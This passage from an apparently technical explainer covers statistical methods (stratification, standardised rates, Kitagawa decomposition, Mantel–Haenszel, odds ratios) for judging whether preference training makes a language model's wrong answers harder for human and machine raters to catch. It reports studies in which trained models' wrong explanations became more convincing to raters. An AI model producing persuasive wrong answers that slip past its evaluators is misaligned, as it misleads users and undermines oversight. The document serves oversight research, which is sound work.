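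In mathematics, the mix of wrong answers moved towards harder questions, as in example A. Tulu's accuracy improved by similar amounts on the two tests, 16 and 15 percentage points, but DPO removed nearly half of its errors on the easier test and only a fifth on the harder one. On the knowledge tests, the mix shifted little or not at all, and with samples of 200 questions a shift of 2.7 points could easily be chance.

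The shift is much larger over all of training. From the pretrained model to the final release, MATH500's share of the errors on the two mathematics tests rose from 55% to 81% for Tulu and from 55% to 73% for OLMo. Tulu's shift of 26 points is close to the 30 points in example A. A study that uses the pretrained model as its before-model is therefore much more exposed to a mix effect than one that uses the model after supervised training.

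Some indirect evidence suggests that hard errors survive preference training. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) compared DPO on the hardest quarter of a set of training prompts with DPO on equally large random samples of the rest. For both models tested, training on the hard prompts produced smaller gains in how often a judge preferred the model's replies. Because the experiment varied the difficulty of the training prompts and measured a judge's preferences, it doesn't directly show which test questions a model stops getting wrong.

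### A pooled improvement that hid a loss

A study of training to reduce bias gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison and a larger shift in the error mix. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and checked whether other kinds of bias changed too. They took their questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, and trained the models on 3,847 questions about gender.

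Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous. One describes parents choosing between a school with a male teacher and a school with a female teacher, and asks who is a good preschool teacher. The right answer is that nobody can tell. In the other half, the disambiguated questions, the text includes the facts needed to answer.

Over both halves together, accuracy rose for every model on every social attribute. The results for questions about physical appearance look different when split.

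| Accuracy on physical appearance | All questions | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

All three models became less accurate on ambiguous questions, by 11.0, 14.3 and 2.4 points, a side effect not visible in the pooled figures. Paraschou and colleagues connect this to Simpson's paradox. Accuracy fell in one context and rose in the other, so this isn't a full reversal. The split between the contexts also stayed close to half and half, so the pooled change is the average of a loss and a larger gain.

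Mistral shows a small mix effect. Before training, it gave no usable answer to 105 of the 1,576 questions, and the accuracy figures exclude these. It failed more often on disambiguated questions, so excluding the failures changed the mix. After training, it failed on only one question. Its accuracy rose by an average of 7.1 points across the two contexts but by 6.5 points when they were pooled, so the changed mix reduced the pooled gain by about 0.6 points.

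These results measure accuracy, and no human rated the answers, but they show how much DPO can change the mix of errors. Among errors on physical appearance, the share from ambiguous questions rose from 18% to 45% for Mistral, from 57% to 83% for Llama, and from 26% to 37% for Qwen. The two groups here are contexts rather than difficulty levels, but the arithmetic is the same. If raters overlooked errors more often in one context than in the other, the change in the pooled approval rate after this training would include a mix effect.

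### Training on automatically checked answers

Many current models are also trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys this method, which replaces the learned reward model of RLHF with a test, such as comparing the final answer with a reference or running the model's code. As long as the checker works, a convincing wrong answer gets no more reward than an obviously wrong one.

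The method has its own tendency to fix some questions and not others. In a common version, the model writes several answers to a problem, and each answer's score, or advantage, depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The model learns only from problems it solves some of the time, because if every answer in the group is right, or every one is wrong, all the rewards are equal. According to Gupta and Joshi, the comparison within the group also underestimates the advantage of good answers to hard problems and overestimates it for easy ones. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes a variant designed to help models learn more from hard problems. Compared with other variants, it raised average accuracy by about 5 points and did best on the hardest tests.

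Tulu's final stage is training of this kind. Between DPO and the final release, its error rate fell from 17.8% to 11.8% on GSM8K and from 54.9% to 51.2% on MATH500, according to Zhu and colleagues. That removed a third of the errors on GSM8K, the easier test, but only a fifteenth of those on MATH500, so MATH500's share of the errors rose from 75.5% to 81.3%. A study that compares an early version of such a model with the final release therefore can't attribute the whole change in its errors to preference training.

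### Do people miss more errors on hard questions?

There is little direct evidence that real models and raters meet the conditions, though it seems obvious that they would. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), who collected expert-annotated wrong solutions for oversight research in *FindTheFlaws*, call it a "plausible hypothesis" that people find solutions harder to check as problems get harder, and leave confirming it to future work.

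Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed people, mostly non-experts recruited online, questions of varying difficulty with a model's output. The participants judged each output correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure. The researchers looked for a safe range of difficulty in which people seldom took a wrong answer for a correct one. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. In the other tasks, people accepted wrong answers too often even when the questions were easy.

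People also didn't reject more outputs as the questions got harder, although they could tell that the questions were hard and the models made more errors on them. If this means that they rejected the same share of *wrong* answers at every level, the false-positive rate didn't change with difficulty. But if they rejected the same share of *all* answers, the rate was probably higher on hard questions. Suppose they reject 20% of all answers at both levels, and the model gets 20% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones wrong. They could catch every error on the easy questions but at most a third of the errors on the hard ones, where the false-positive rate would be at least two thirds.

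The second reading is more natural given the comparison with avoidance, which is a share of all answers. It would mean that people overlook more errors on hard questions. The anagrams are an important exception, because a long anagram is hard for the model to solve, but any rater can check a proposed solution by comparing the letters.

The false-positive rate can be very high on questions that most people get wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw a model's answers to questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When the model gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its correct ones. They also spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers attributed this to their deliberate choice of hard questions and warned against generalising from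 it. The experiment had no matching set of easy questions, so it can't show how much the false-positive rate differs between easy and hard questions.

No published human study appears to report false-positive rates at each difficulty level before and after preference training. Wen and colleagues reported how the human false-positive rate changed with RLHF, but that change doesn't measure how the rate differs between difficulty levels.

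### Machine checkers show no consistent gap

Experiments with language models as checkers are far larger. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models both to write answers and to check them, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in reasoning about text, from 12 benchmarks. The checkers received the problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

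The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by having all 15 models attempt it 64 times each and averaging their success rates. They then divided the problems into four equal groups by this average.

Checkers recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. This held in all three subjects and across model families.

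If human raters behaved like this, the shifts in the error mix described above would still occur but would not affect the pooled rate, so the objection to pooled rates would no longer hold.

Strong models make few mistakes on easy problems, so the wrong answers in the easiest group come disproportionately from weak models, and checkers catch weak models' errors more often. That alone should make errors on easy problems look easier to catch. The overall figures showed no such trend, so any one model's errors may be somewhat harder to catch on easy problems.

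Some of the figures from Zhu and colleagues fit this suggestion. They used three language models as raters, and first had them judge each answer without the model's explanation. This split the wrong answers into those the raters could already reject and those they could not. The raters then judged the answers again with the explanation. Comparing an easier and a harder test within each group, for Tulu and OLMo before and after DPO and on both pairs of tests, gives 16 comparisons. In 14 of them, the raters rejected a larger share of the errors on the harder test. The overall rejection rate could still be lower on the harder test, because it also depends on how many of each test's errors fall into each group.

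A gap in that direction would reverse the expected bias. If raters overlook more errors on *easy* questions, a shift towards hard errors, like the one DPO produced in mathematics, lowers the pooled approval rate. The pooled rate would then be more likely to hide a real rise in approval than to show a false one.

#### The same problems, written up by stronger models

Approval of wrong answers depended far more on which model wrote them than on the difficulty of the problem. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as checker, approved 32% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B.

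Zhou, Xu and colleagues ruled out a mix effect as the cause of this difference. They kept only the problems for which every writer had produced at least one wrong answer. They then picked one wrong answer per problem from each writer at random, and averaged the results of eight such draws. Each writer's rate therefore gives the same weight to the same problems. It is a standardised rate, calculated on a version of the both-wrong set with 15 models instead of two.

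To find the reason, the researchers had another model search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. Stronger writers made fewer of these surface errors. They tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. So wrong answers to the same problem can differ greatly in how convincing they are. Because these two writers differ in family, size and age, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

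#### Checkers that reason at length

Two reasoning models are an important exception to the missing trend. Zhou, Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where they write much longer reasoning before giving a verdict. Both models rejected more wrong answers on easier problems in all three subjects. A mix effect requires this gap between easier and harder problems. Since models that reason at length are now common, these two may be a better guide to today's machine checkers than the 15 in the main experiment.

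### Why machine checkers may not stand in for people

The way these checkers work helps explain why difficulty made so little difference to how they judged wrong answers. Many solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they had been given. When a problem is too hard for such a checker, its own solution is wrong too, but usually differs from the writer's, so it rejects the writer's wrong answer for a bad reason. It can reject correct answers to hard problems in the same way. Gupta and Joshi report from this study that checkers rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

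A simple model shows how much this depends on the format of the question. Suppose a question has k options, the checker solves it correctly with probability p, and wrong choices by the writer and the checker are random and independent. The checker approves a wrong answer only when it happens to make the same mistake:

false-positive rate = (1 − p) / (k − 1)

Now suppose the checker's success rate falls from 90% on easy questions to 60% on hard ones. With ten options, as on MMLU-Pro, the false-positive rate rises by only 3 points, from about 1% to 4%. With two options it rises by 30 points, from 10% to 40%, because if the checker and the writer are both wrong, they must have picked the same option.

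Many of the problems in the machine experiments were open-ended mathematics or questions with ten options, for which this model predicts almost no gap. The reading questions that Wen and colleagues gave to people had two options. This difference in format can't be the whole explanation, because the checkers also showed no trend on reasoning problems with three or four options, and real mistakes are not random. But it is a good reason not to apply the machine result to a two-option test with human raters.

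People may also respond differently from machine checkers when they can't solve a problem. A machine checker that has produced its own wrong solution can compare the answer with it, while a person with three minutes may have no solution to compare and may go by whether the argument sounds competent.

Direct comparisons between people and machines are only moderately reassuring. Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates and three language models judge answers to 40 competition problems. When both groups saw the model's explanation and the language models answered without further reasoning, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Seeing explanations raised the language models' accuracy from 55% to 85%, while the students' accuracy fell slightly, from 84% to 81%. All 40 problems came from the middle of the difficulty range, so the study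 doesn't show whether people and machines agree about errors on much easier or harder ones.

Adding more machine raters may not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges are worth only about two independent votes.

How hard a task is to solve is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a machine to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checkers were more accurate overall on tasks that models solved more often. But Sudoku puzzles were easier to check than their difficulty for solvers would suggest, because checking a finished grid takes far less work than filling it in. Checking a product of two matrices doesn't save work in this way. The size of the gap therefore probably varies by task, for machines as well as for people.

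### How large could the mix effect be?

We can at least use the measured shifts in the error mix to calculate how much a given gap between the groups' false-positive rates would change the overall rate. The table shows the results of multiplying some of these shifts by each of two hypothetical gaps.

| Training and questions | Shift in the error mix | Mix effect with a 20-point gap | Mix effect with a 40-point gap |
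| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo, DPO only, mathematics | 6.3 points | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Tulu, DPO only, mathematics | 8.5 points | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Llama 3.1, gender DPO, physical appearance | 25.6 points | 5.1 points | 10.2 points |
| Tulu, pretrained model to final release, mathematics | 25.8 points | 5.2 points | 10.3 points |

For ordinary DPO on its own, even a 40-point gap moves the pooled rate by only 2 or 3 points. That can't explain a large rise in approval, but it matters when the rise is small. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, DPO raised the machine raters' approval of wrong answers in 14 of 16 groups, and the average rise across all 16 was 3.9 points. They conclude that preference training makes the explanations behind wrong answers more convincing. However, their groups depend on each model's own answers, so part of the rise could come from changes in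 which questions are in each group between the two stages.

The larger shifts could raise a pooled rate by 10 points, or lower it by 10 if raters overlook more errors in the group that shrinks. Correcting for this requires measuring how often people approve wrong answers at each difficulty level, on the same kind of task and under the same time limit as the study being corrected.

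## How do stratification and reweighting remove the effect of the mix?

Once researchers know how often raters approve wrong answers at each difficulty level, they can remove the effect of the mix with arithmetic that dates from the 1840s. They either compare the two models level by level or average the level rates using the same weights for both models. Choosing the weights is harder than doing the arithmetic, and the choice sometimes determines whether the average rises or falls.

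### Reporting each level separately

Stratification means splitting the wrong answers by difficulty and calculating a false-positive rate for each level. The results for example A, the invented test with 500 easy and 500 hard questions, are below. The 95% margins of error are in percentage points and assume that verdicts are independent.

| Example A | Wrong answers | Approved | False-positive rate | Margin |
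| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, before-model | 300 | 60 | 20% | ±4.5 |
| Easy, after-model | 60 | 9 | 15% | ±9.0 |
| Hard, before-model | 300 | 180 | 60% | ±5.5 |
| Hard, after-model | 240 | 132 | 55% | ±6.3 |

The rate falls by 5 points at both levels, and a shift between easy and hard errors can't have caused either fall. If a study publishes only one result, it should be a table like this, because readers can use it to calculate the other results, including averages with weights the researchers didn't consider.

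The after-model's 15% comes from only 60 wrong answers, so its margin of error is twice as wide as the before-model's. A reader who saw only the drop from 20% to 15%, without the counts, would probably take the change more seriously than the data justify.

### Standardised rates

With ten levels instead of two, the table becomes noisy and hard to take in, and most readers will want a single figure for each model. A standardised rate provides one, by averaging the level rates with weights v(d) that add up to 1 and are the same for both models:

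standardised rate = sum over levels of v(d) × f(d)

With each group weighted at 50%, the standardised rate is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40% for the model before preference training and 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 55 = 35% for the model after it.

Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the method to a dispute at the Statistical Society of London. Edwin Chadwick had proposed comparing the health of districts by their average age at death. The actuary F. G. P. Neison objected in January 1844 that no two districts had the same mix of ages. He calculated what each district's average age at death would have been with London's mix of ages.

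Neison also described the opposite calculation, now called indirect standardisation, which applies one group's rates to the other group's mix. If raters had approved the after-model's errors at the before-model's rates, they would have approved 20% of the 60 easy errors and 60% of the 240 hard ones, or 12 + 144 = 156. They actually approved 141, about 10% fewer.

This version is useful for checking published studies because it needs fewer figures. A paper may report the total number of the after-model's errors that raters approved without breaking it down by difficulty. A reader can still calculate the expected total and compare it with the reported one if the paper gives the after-model's accuracy and the before-model's false-positive rate at each difficulty level.

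Either calculation removes only the differences that the levels capture. Keiding and Clayton reproduce an 1882 table in which the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard compared 341 deaths among doctors with the number expected from the death rates of the general male population. Adjusting for age alone gave 301 expected deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When he also adjusted for whether the doctors lived in Copenhagen, a provincial town or the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and medicine looked fairly healthy.

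### Weighting single answers

Researchers can get the same standardised rate by giving each wrong answer its own weight:

weight = target share of the answer's level / actual share of the answer's level

Easy errors make up 20% of the after-model's errors but 50% of the target mix, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Hard errors make up 80% of its errors and also 50% of the target mix, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The 9 approved easy errors then count as 22.5 and the 132 approved hard errors as 82.5, for a total of 105. The weights of all the errors add up to 300, so the weighted approval rate is 105/300 = 35%, as before. The before-model's errors already have the target mix, so each has a weight of 1.

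Keiding and Clayton note that some standardised rates are a form of inverse probability weighting, a common tool in causal analysis. To match the combined mix of both models' errors, each after-model error gets a weight of one divided by the after-model's share of all errors at its difficulty level. In example A, the after-model made 60 of the 360 easy errors, so each of its easy errors gets a weight of six.

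For two levels, weighting individual answers takes more steps to reach the same number. But because each answer has its own weight, researchers can use the weights to standardise other measurements, such as how long raters spent on each error. They can also calculate the weights from several features of a question at once instead of from a few levels.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights usually make a result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few answers. In example A, the after-model's 60 easy errors affect its standardised rate as much as its 240 hard ones.

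The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of this loss, the effective sample size. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The after-model's weights add up to 300, and their squares add up to 60 × 6.25 + 240 × 0.391 = 468.75. The effective sample size is 300²/468.75 = 192, so the 300 weighted answers carry about as much information as 192 unweighted ones.

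That figure is too pessimistic for example A. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as *balance* (2023), a paper on a similar package, notes. Here the weights come from difficulty, which strongly affects approval. Little and Vartivarian (2005) explain in *Does weighting for nonresponse increase the variance of survey means?* that the formula is a good approximation when the variable behind the weights is only weakly related to the outcome, and that weighting can sometimes reduce the variance.

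Researchers who have the verdicts don't need the approximation, because they can calculate the variance directly:

variance of the standardised rate = sum over levels of v(d)² × f(d) × (1 − f(d)) / number of errors at level d

For the after-model, this gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points from Kish's formula. The standardised rate is about as precise as a 35% rate from a simple random sample of 288 answers. Kish's formula is more useful for planning a study, when nobody knows yet how approval will vary.

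Even so, example A is too small a study to settle much. The standardised change is −5 points with a margin of 6.6, so the fall within levels could easily be chance. The pooled change is +7 points with a margin of 6.9, so the rise is just statistically significant, even though it comes entirely from the error mix. Reducing the margin on the standardised change to 3 points would take nearly five times as many questions.

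### Kitagawa's split

Standardised rates show how approval changed with the mix held fixed. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide a change in an overall rate into that part and a part that comes from the mix. Keiding and Clayton give her formula, which for wrong answers becomes:

change in pooled rate = sum of (change in f × average w) + sum of (change in w × average f)

Here f is the false-positive rate at a level, w is that level's share of the errors, and each average is the mean of the values before and after preference training.

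The first sum is the within-level part. In example A, the average shares are 35% easy and 65% hard, and both rates fall by 5 points, so this part is 0.35 × (−5) + 0.65 × (−5) = −5 points. The second sum is the mix part. The average rates are 17.5% for easy errors and 57.5% for hard ones. The easy share falls by 0.3 and the hard share rises by 0.3, so this part is −0.3 × 17.5 + 0.3 × 57.5 = +12 points. The two parts add up to the pooled rise of 7 points.

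#### Why the split depends on a convention

Each level contributes f × w to the pooled rate, which is the area of a rectangle with sides f and w. If both sides grow, the rectangle gains a strip from the change in f, another from the change in w, and a small corner that exists only because both changed. The data don't determine which change to attribute the corner to, and Kitagawa's averages divide it equally between them.

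In example A the corners cancel out because both rates fall by the same amount. They don't cancel in example C, which is also an invented test. The models make the same numbers of errors as in example A, but approval falls from 20% to 10% on easy errors and rises from 60% to 65% on hard ones. The pooled rate rises from 40% to 54%.

| How to split the 14-point rise in example C | Within-level part | Mix part | Corner |
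| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before-model's mix, after-model's rates | −2.5 | +16.5 | – |
| After-model's mix, before-model's rates | +2.0 | +12.0 | – |
| Averages of both (Kitagawa) | −0.25 | +14.25 | – |
| Before-model's mix and rates, corner kept separate | −2.5 | +12.0 | +4.5 |

All four rows add up to 14, but depending on the convention, errors of a given difficulty became less convincing, became more convincing, or hardly changed.

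In *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, Das Gupta argues for the averages. Between 1940 and 1988, the US birth rate fell by 3.536 per 1,000 people. With 1940 as the base, lower birth rates within groups of the same age and sex account for 2.940 of the fall and changes in the population account for 0.620. These add up to 3.560, slightly more than the actual fall. Das Gupta saw no reason to prefer 1940 as the base, and quoted Kitagawa's argument that the average population is a logical choice when rates and population are both changing. With averages, the parts are 2.928 and 0.608, which add up to exactly 3.536.

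The choice hardly matters in that example because the corner is only 0.024. Recent work in economics treats the choice more cautiously. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that two-part splits depend on which group is the reference. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which studies changes in jobs' exposure to AI, keeps the corner separate in its main analysis and reports Kitagawa's version as an alternative.

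For preference training, the averages are a reasonable default for describing a pooled change. They are less suitable for measuring how convincing errors became, because neither model's errors are 35% easy and 65% hard.

#### The mix part is not a mistake

The mix part can reflect a real difference, so it shouldn't be dismissed as an illusion. Das Gupta also warns that the parts of such a split describe associations and aren't necessarily causes. One of the manual's examples is a full reversal in real data. In 1960, the death rate of newborn babies in the United States was 8.91 per 1,000 higher for non-white babies than for white ones. Differences in birth weight contributed 10.19 and differences in the mothers' ages 0.22, while the within-level part was −1.50. At the same birth weight and mother's age, the non-white death rate was therefore slightly lower on average. The higher overall death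 rate was still real, and most of the problem was that far more non-white babies had dangerously low birth weights.

Training caused both parts of the change in example A. The part due to the mix is misleading only if it is taken as evidence that individual errors became more convincing.

### When the weights decide the sign

If the false-positive rate moves the same way at every level, the weights can't affect the direction of the standardised change. In example A, the standardised change is −5 points with any set of weights.

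If the rate rises at one level and falls at another, the weights can determine whether the reweighted rate rises or falls. In example C, equal weights give a change of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 5 = −2.5 points, and weights of 20% easy and 80% hard give 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = +2 points. The change is positive when the hard weight is above two thirds.

There are at least four sensible sources of weights, and each suits a different question.

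| Source of the weights | Easy / hard in example C | What researchers learn | Change in example C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All test questions | 50 / 50 | How approval changed if errors at each level count in proportion to the test's questions | −2.5 points |
| Before-model's errors | 50 / 50 | How approval would have changed if training had left the error mix alone | −2.5 points |
| After-model's errors | 20 / 80 | Whether the errors that the model makes now pass more often than earlier errors of the same difficulty | +2.0 points |
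| Errors expected in use | 70 / 30 (assumed) | How approval changed for the mix of errors that users are likely to meet | −5.5 points |

The top two rows agree only because the before-model in this example gets the same share of easy and hard questions wrong.

The after-model's errors are a natural choice of weights for a study of one model, since people now have to catch these errors. They work poorly for comparing several trained models, because each model would have its own weights. Keiding and Clayton mention that in 1934 the statistician Udny Yule criticised using indirect standardisation to compare several populations, which has the same problem. Using the mix of test questions avoids it, but that mix reflects what the test's writers chose to include.

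Weights from expected use require the most information. Researchers must know what people will ask and how often the model gets each kind of question wrong. They must also assume that the changes measured on the test hold for users' questions of the same difficulty. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes the same assumption for applying clinical trials to new populations. In its example, a drug for high blood pressure prevented about 6 strokes per 1,000 patients over five years among those at mild risk and 80 per 1,000 among those at moderate risk. In a population split evenly between the two groups, the drug would prevent 43 strokes per 1,000 people. If 90% were at mild risk, it would prevent about 13.

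When the sign of the average change depends on the weights, the most informative result is that the levels moved in opposite directions. In example C, training made easy errors easier to catch and hard errors harder to catch, which no average can show. Researchers who still want an average should choose the weights before they see the verdicts, so that they can't pick the weights that give the result they prefer.

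### What the pooled rate is good for

The pooled rate is the right one for deciding how many checks each answer needs. In example A, a rater who checks a wrong answer from the after-model has a 47% chance of approving it. The standardised rate of 35% would be wrong here, because it describes a mix of errors that the after-model doesn't make.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example from baseball. Batters seem to strike out more often than they used to, although they have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones. This is probably because pitchers now throw more of the difficult ones. One needs the overall strikeout rate to predict the number of strikeouts in the next game, but has to compare pitches of similar difficulty to judge whether batters have improved.

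The pooled rate also describes real use only if the test questions resemble users' questions. Suppose 90% of users' questions are easy, and both models have the same error rates and false-positive rates at each level as in example A. For every 1,000 questions, the before-model makes 540 easy errors and 60 hard ones, and raters approve 144 of the 600, or 24%. The after-model makes 108 easy errors and 48 hard ones, and raters approve about 43 of the 156, or 27%. The pooled rate still rises, but the 47% from the test greatly overstates how often raters would approve the deployed model's errors.

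### Levels with few or no errors

Training can leave too few errors at a difficulty level to estimate the approval rate precisely. If the after-model makes only four errors on easy questions and raters approve one, the observed rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. If easy questions have a weight of 50%, those four answers alone give the standardised rate a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

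If the after-model makes no easy errors, it has no false-positive rate at that level, and the standardised rate is undefined for any weights that include easy errors. Software may drop the level for one model without warning, which makes the comparison meaningless. Researchers can instead drop it for both models, as long as they state that the result covers only hard questions.

The best solution is usually to ask more questions at the difficulty level that has too few errors. The after-model in example A gets 12% of easy questions wrong, so asking 2,000 easy questions instead of 500 would produce about 240 errors instead of 60. That would cut the margin of error on the approval rate for easy wrong answers from 9 points to about 4.5. The extra questions would change both pooled rates, but they wouldn't bias the standardised rates as long as the weights stay the same.

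An easier solution is to merge neighbouring levels. Each merged level has more errors, but merging hides any shift in the mix within that level. Merging the two levels in example A produces the pooled rates again, with the whole mix effect. Researchers should therefore merge only as much as they have to, and merge the same levels for both models.

### Repeated questions and raters

The margins given so far treat every verdict as independent. In real studies, several raters may judge the same answer, both models may get the same question wrong, and each rater judges many answers. Verdicts that share a question or a rater tend to be alike, so the margins have to account for this.

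Differences in leniency between raters can make the estimated approval rate much less precise. Suppose 10 raters each judge 30 of the after-model's errors, and two verdicts by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05 because some raters are more lenient than others. A standard formula then multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 300 verdicts give an estimate only about as precise as 122 independent ones would.

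If every rater judges a similar mix of errors from both models, a lenient rater raises both approval rates, and most of the effect on the comparison cancels out. But when different people rate each model, the measured difference between the models includes the difference in the raters' leniency.

Using questions that both models get wrong can make the comparison more precise, in addition to its advantages for measuring difficulty. Some questions tend to produce plausible errors from any model, and comparing two errors on the same question removes that source of variation.

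Researchers can use the bootstrap to deal with repeated questions. They draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, and keep all the answers and verdicts for each one. They then recalculate the standardised change, repeat both steps a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing raters at random as well accounts for differences between them.

### Mantel–Haenszel and regression

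Epidemiologists often summarise stratified data with a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959. It produces a single odds ratio for all levels. At each level, let a and b be the numbers of after-model errors that raters approved and rejected, c and d the same numbers for the before-model, and N the total. Then:

Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio = sum of (a × d / N) / sum of (b × c / N)

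In example A, the odds ratio is 0.71 for easy errors and 0.81 for hard ones. The Mantel–Haenszel summary odds ratio is (6 + 29.3)/(8.5 + 36) = 0.79, which correctly shows a fall in approval. The pooled table shows a rise, with an odds ratio of 1.33.

Mantel and Haenszel distinguished between weighting levels by precision and weighting them by importance. Their own method approximately weights by precision, giving more influence to levels with more data. In 1954, William Cochran had proposed similar weights for differences in rates. Each level is weighted in proportion to n × n′ / (n + n′), where n and n′ are the two models' numbers of errors at that level. In example C, this gives hard errors a weight of 73% and produces a rise of 0.9 points. But these weights come from the sample sizes and don't correspond to any group of errors that somebody might care about.

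The choice of weights matters little if the effect is about the same at every level, because all weights then give about the same answer. Mantel and Haenszel thought this assumption usually unrealistic and didn't want to rely on it. Keiding and Clayton conclude that the Mantel-Haenszel summary odds ratio is useful only when the odds ratios are fairly stable across levels. In example C, the odds of approval more than halved for easy errors and rose by about a quarter for hard ones, but the summary odds ratio is 1.05, which suggests that training barely changed anything.

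The method's main strength is that it works with many small levels, even when each one is a single matched pair. Other estimates can fail in that case. For example, the statistician Tosiya Sato expected the maximum-likelihood estimate of a common difference in rates to be inconsistent when data are spread thinly over many levels, meaning that adding more small levels wouldn't make the estimate converge on the true value.

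Regression is the usual alternative when there are too many levels or several measures of difficulty. A logistic regression predicts the log odds of approval from the question's difficulty and which model wrote the answer. It can use difficulty as a continuous score and include terms for individual raters and questions. But it makes assumptions about the shape of the relationship between difficulty and approval, and its simplest form assumes that training changed the odds by the same factor at every difficulty. Researchers can test this second assumption by adding an interaction between training and difficulty. In example C, leaving out the interaction would hide the main finding.

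### Why odds ratios change when levels are combined

Odds ratios can differ between pooled and split data even if both models have exactly the same error mix. Colnet and colleagues give a clear example, with invented figures that mimic a randomised trial. Among women, 60% of those who take a drug have the outcome, compared with 20% of those who don't. Among men, the figures are 3.5% and 0.6%. The odds ratio is 6 for each sex. Men and women are equally likely to take the drug, so there is no mix effect, but the odds ratio for everyone together is only 3.9. (Colnet and colleagues give the inverses, about 0.17 and 0.26.)

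Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and it happens because odds don't rise in a straight line with rates. In the earlier example with an odds ratio of about 4 at both levels, approval rose by 30 points where it started at 20%, but by only 14 points where it started at 80%. The pooled rate started at 50% and rose by the average of these, 22 points. It would have had to rise by 30 points to produce an odds ratio of 4.

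Differences in percentage points don't have this problem. In the drug example, the difference is 40 points for women and 2.9 for men. Women are one eleventh of the population, so the weighted average is 6.3 points, the same as the overall difference.

The odds-ratio problem can lead researchers to see a mix effect where none exists. A common check is to test whether the odds ratio for training changes when difficulty is added to a logistic regression. But as *Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains, such a change can come from non-collapsibility as well as from a real imbalance between the groups. Non-collapsibility alone moves the pooled odds ratio towards 1 (no effect), but never past it. The shift is large only if the odds ratio within levels is far from 1 and the levels have very different approval rates. For example, if the odds ratio is 1.25 at each of two equally common difficulty levels,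 with starting rates of 20% and 60%, the pooled odds ratio is 1.20. So if the odds ratio changes from above 1 to below 1, non-collapsibility can't be the only reason.

There is still a case for using odds. Cochran argued that when rates vary a lot between levels, an effect is more likely to be constant on a scale such as log odds than in percentage points. For instance, the approval rate cannot fall by 5 percentage points at a level where raters approve only 3% of errors, but the odds can fall by a fifth at any level.

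The scale also affects which level seems to have changed more. In example A, approval fell by 5 points at both levels. In relative terms, it fell by a quarter for easy errors and by a twelfth for hard ones, so the easy level seems to have improved more. But the rejection rate rose from 80% to 85% for easy errors and from 40% to 45% for hard ones, and by the relative change in that rate, the hard level improved more. Colnet and colleagues point out that whether an effect varies between groups generally depends on how one measures it.

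Researchers can get the advantages of both scales by fitting a model in log odds and reporting the result in percentage points. *Regression and Causality* (2020) advises against using the odds ratio from a logistic regression to estimate the overall effect. Researchers can instead use the fitted regression to predict the chance of approval for every error in the target mix, once as if the before-model had written it and once as if the after-model had. The average of each set of predictions is a standardised rate, and subtracting the before-model's rate from the after-model's gives the change in percentage points.

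## How should difficulty be measured, and how finely?

Standardised rates remove a mix effect only if the difficulty levels sort questions by whatever makes raters miss errors. Most measures of difficulty instead capture how hard a question is to answer.

### Hard to answer or hard to check

Some questions are hard to answer but easy to check, such as long anagrams. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also give the example of factorisation, where finding the prime factors of a large number can be extremely hard but checking them is trivial by comparison. Checking can also be harder than answering. A model with a 60-page contract in its input may easily name the person who signed it, but a rater has to search the contract to catch a wrong name.

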